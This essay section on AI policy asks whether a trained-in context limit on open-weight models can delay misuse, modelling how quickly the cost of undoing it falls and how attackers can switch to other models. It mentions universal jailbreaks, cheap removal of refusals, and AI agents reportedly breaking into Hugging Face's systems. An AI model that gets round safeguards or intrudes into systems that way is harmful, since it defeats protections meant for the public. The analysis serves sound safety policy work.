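The fourth premise of the case for a context limit is that lifting it stays expensive for as long as the model is worth misusing. Developers set the limit once, before release, but attackers can keep trying new methods on it for years. Ordinary progress could make lifting the limit gradually cheaper, and a new idea could make it suddenly much cheaper. Attackers may also lose interest in the model once someone else releases a better one.

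### Old weights, new methods

Within two months of Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023, Peng and colleagues had lengthened its context with YaRN. In December 2025, Gelberg and colleagues used the same weights to test DroPE. After the release, Meta could not have protected the copies already in circulation from such modifications.

The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can patch these closed models on their own servers. An open-weight developer can't patch copies that others have already downloaded, so it has to leave a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. The faster methods improve, the larger that margin has to be.

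### How quickly the cost could fall

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to the same level of ability. If the cost of undoing a limit fell in the same way, the cost after t years would be:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

C0 is the cost at release and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. With a g of 3, the cost falls to a third every year. The time it takes to reach some lower cost C is:

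t = ln(C0 / C) / ln(g)

Suppose a limit costs $1 million to undo at release, which is near the top of the range for adding attention layers to a purely recurrent model. A small context extension of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model costs about $200 today. The $1 million cost would have to fall 5,000-fold to reach that level, and the natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.52.

Published estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at roughly 3, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) at 6. The highest estimate, 60, is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The table also shows how long the cost would take to fall to $50,000, which an organised criminal group could probably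 afford.

| Yearly gain | Years until $50,000 | Years until $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| 6x | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 60x | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Serious attackers could therefore pay to undo the limit years before doing so became as cheap as removing refusals. If a model's only limit is the short context length it was trained on, the calculation is hardly needed, because extending that length is already cheap.

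The formula assumes that the price of computing stays constant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford report that hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year. If g is 3, that decline would raise the yearly gain to a factor of 4.3 and shorten the 7.8 years to 5.9. But prices can also rise, as H100 rental prices recently did.

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate covers the longest period. Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, tested on how well they predicted standard collections of text. They fitted an equation in which error falls as models and training sets grow, and each parameter and token counts for more every year. The computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, the $1 million barrier would take 4.6 to 14.6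 years to fall to $200. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out later techniques such as training models to reason.

For the 2025 estimate, Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, which usually arrive together, they compared models within three Llama families, where Meta had used one training recipe at several sizes. The average gain was 6x a year, but the estimates for individual families were 4x, 5x and 20x, and the uncertainty ranged from 1x to 50x. The team left out distilled models because some of their ability comes from the computing used to train a larger model.

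MIRI used a simpler method. For each of several scores on a general index of ten benchmarks, it recorded the smallest training run that had reached that score so far. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a median of 16x a year. A weighted average gave 57x, which the title rounds up. The method is sensitive to unusual cases, and at one score level it produced a gain of about 30,000x a year. A commenter objected that two inefficiently trained models were largely responsible for the result, but removing both lowered the average only to 44x and left the median at 16x. MIRI's best guess is 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 200x. At 20x, the barrier would last 2.8 years.

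Much of the difference comes from what each study tried to measure. MIRI looked at catch-up, meaning how quickly developers find ways to reach an existing ability with less computing. These developers know the goal is achievable, and they can train on the output of stronger models. An attacker who wants to lengthen a context window is in a similar position, because many models with long windows already exist, and this is a reason to take the higher rates seriously. But MIRI counted only the computing used in training, and newer models often reach their scores by using more computing when they run. Developers may also have trained newer models to do well on the benchmarks in the index.

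Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a figure of about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. It suggests that much of the gain came from better training data and much of the rest from a few inventions, because these save more computing in larger training runs. A billion-token context extension takes about 10^20 operations, which is tiny by current standards, so an attacker might not get the savings that large developers do.

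A more basic problem is that these rates describe the compute needed to train a generally capable model, and nobody seems to have measured an equivalent rate for context extension. Token counts in published extension methods rose from about half a billion for Chen and colleagues' shorter extensions in 2023 to 40 billion for ProLong in 2024, and were 20 billion for DroPE on Llama 2 7B in 2025. The later counts are higher because researchers wanted longer windows and set harder tests, so they don't show that extension became more difficult. Estimating g would require fixing a model, a length and a test, then tracking the least compute any method needs to pass. Without that estimate, the table shows only how much its results depend on g.

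### When the cost drops all at once

Context extension hasn't improved steadily either. A developer who tested LLaMA's 2,048-token limit with ordinary fine-tuning in May 2023 would have found it very hard to raise. A month later, position interpolation could lengthen the window sixteenfold in 1,000 training steps.

Progress in pretraining also seems to have been uneven. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), long periods of small refinements alternate with rare changes of architecture. The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. A smooth trend line may therefore fit a decade of progress well and still be badly wrong about a particular year.

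Later training methods such as DroPE have been smaller advances. But recursive language models get around the context window without changing the weights, so a developer who had tested only how hard the weights were to retrain would have missed them.

A forecast can allow for surprises by including a yearly chance of sudden failure. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that someone discovers an easy way to lift the limit, a barrier that would otherwise last 4.8 years at a gain of 6x has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real chance must depend on the kind of limit. It is probably high for a short trained length, because so many engineers want longer windows and much of the ability is already in the weights. A purely recurrent model may be safer, because renumbering the positions can't bring back details it has discarded.

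### Attackers can switch models

Even if nobody lifts a limit, it stops mattering once attackers can download an equally capable model without it. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They compared scores on Epoch's index of general capability and counted an open model as having caught up if it was not significantly worse. When they required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

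The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has been narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

These estimates may be too low. Edwards and Emberson point out that closed labs don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers aim more at the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's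 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Even if the true lag is closer to a year, the $1 million barrier would take longer than that to fall to $200 at any of the estimated rates of algorithmic progress. After four months, the barrier would still be about $690,000 if algorithms improve 3x a year, or $255,000 if they improve 60x a year. If a limit is really that expensive to undo, a rival model will probably make it irrelevant before better algorithms do.

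The lag behind closed models also gives the longest estimate of how long a limit would delay attackers. It would apply if a leading closed lab published the weights of its best model with a short window. Most open-weight developers, however, compete with other open-weight developers whose models are often about as good. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, already has a million-token window. If another company released a similarly capable model with a 4,096-token window, the limit would not delay attackers, because they could use GLM-5.3 instead.

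OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows how little one company's caution can achieve. OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI had justified the release partly by arguing that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target, since every release raises the baseline for judging the next one.

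A limit may also drive lawful users to other suppliers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand towards providers that are harder to oversee. Part of its evidence is a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The survey is only loosely relevant, because a short window is a much milder restriction than a ban. But someone who needs to summarise a long contract won't use a model limited to 4,096 tokens when free models accept sixty times as many.

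If all the leading open-weight developers accepted the same limit, attackers couldn't avoid it by switching to another leading open-weight model. Özcan and colleagues propose shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. Such standards would have to cover both Chinese and American companies, and a single capable developer outside them could undo most of the benefit. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models so far.

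### When a temporary limit is worth having

Supporters of a context limit can still argue that a few months' delay is useful. *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that closed models' lead over open ones would give about six months to warn people of dangerous AI and prepare for it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a narrower lead leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

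The value of a delay depends on what defenders can finish before it ends. Six months may be enough to repair a list of known software flaws. Özcan and colleagues also want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and a delay would help if that screening were already being introduced. A delay helps less when organisations can't adapt quickly. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

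The time gained by a limit may also go unused. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments will act on criminal misuse only after a first serious incident. If that is right, delaying the incident mostly delays the response, and the models will be stronger by the time governments act.

Defenders may need the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A short context window might have made the model less useful for that work.

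A developer who wants a six-month delay could instead hold the weights back for six months. This is more reliable than a context limit, because attackers can't retrain a model they don't have. But releasing a limited version lets the public use the model in the meantime. That seems a reasonable trade if the developer has tested the model with a long window and would accept someone extending the limit.

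A context limit is most useful when a model is well ahead of every other open model, because attackers then have no good substitute. But outside teams will also be most eager to extend the model then. They produced long-context versions of Llama 3 within two weeks, so a limit that comes only from training on short contexts would last for only a small part of the model's lead. For the limit to last longer, the developer would need a design that resists extension, such as one with no full attention. The developer would also have to stop attackers from using external memory to make up for the short context, and nobody has yet shown how to do that.

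Another defence of the idea is that several weak limits might add up to a strong one, though combining them does more to protect against sudden discoveries than to raise an attacker's costs. An attacker who has to spend $2.50 on removing refusals and $7,800 on extending the context spends $7,802.50, nearly all of it on the more expensive step. But if two limits each have a one-in-three chance of lasting five years, and they fail independently, there is a 56% chance that at least one of them lasts that long.

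That calculation is valid only if either limit alone would prevent the harm and no single method defeats both. Data filtering and a short window don't clearly meet these conditions, because retrieval software can help an attacker get around both. Filtering combined with a purely recurrent design might do better, since an attacker would need scarce data to undo the filtering and engineering work to undo the design. But each would provide a backup for the other only on tasks that require both specialist knowledge and exact recall of long texts. Filtering out biology data, for example, would not help prevent an ordinary network intrusion.
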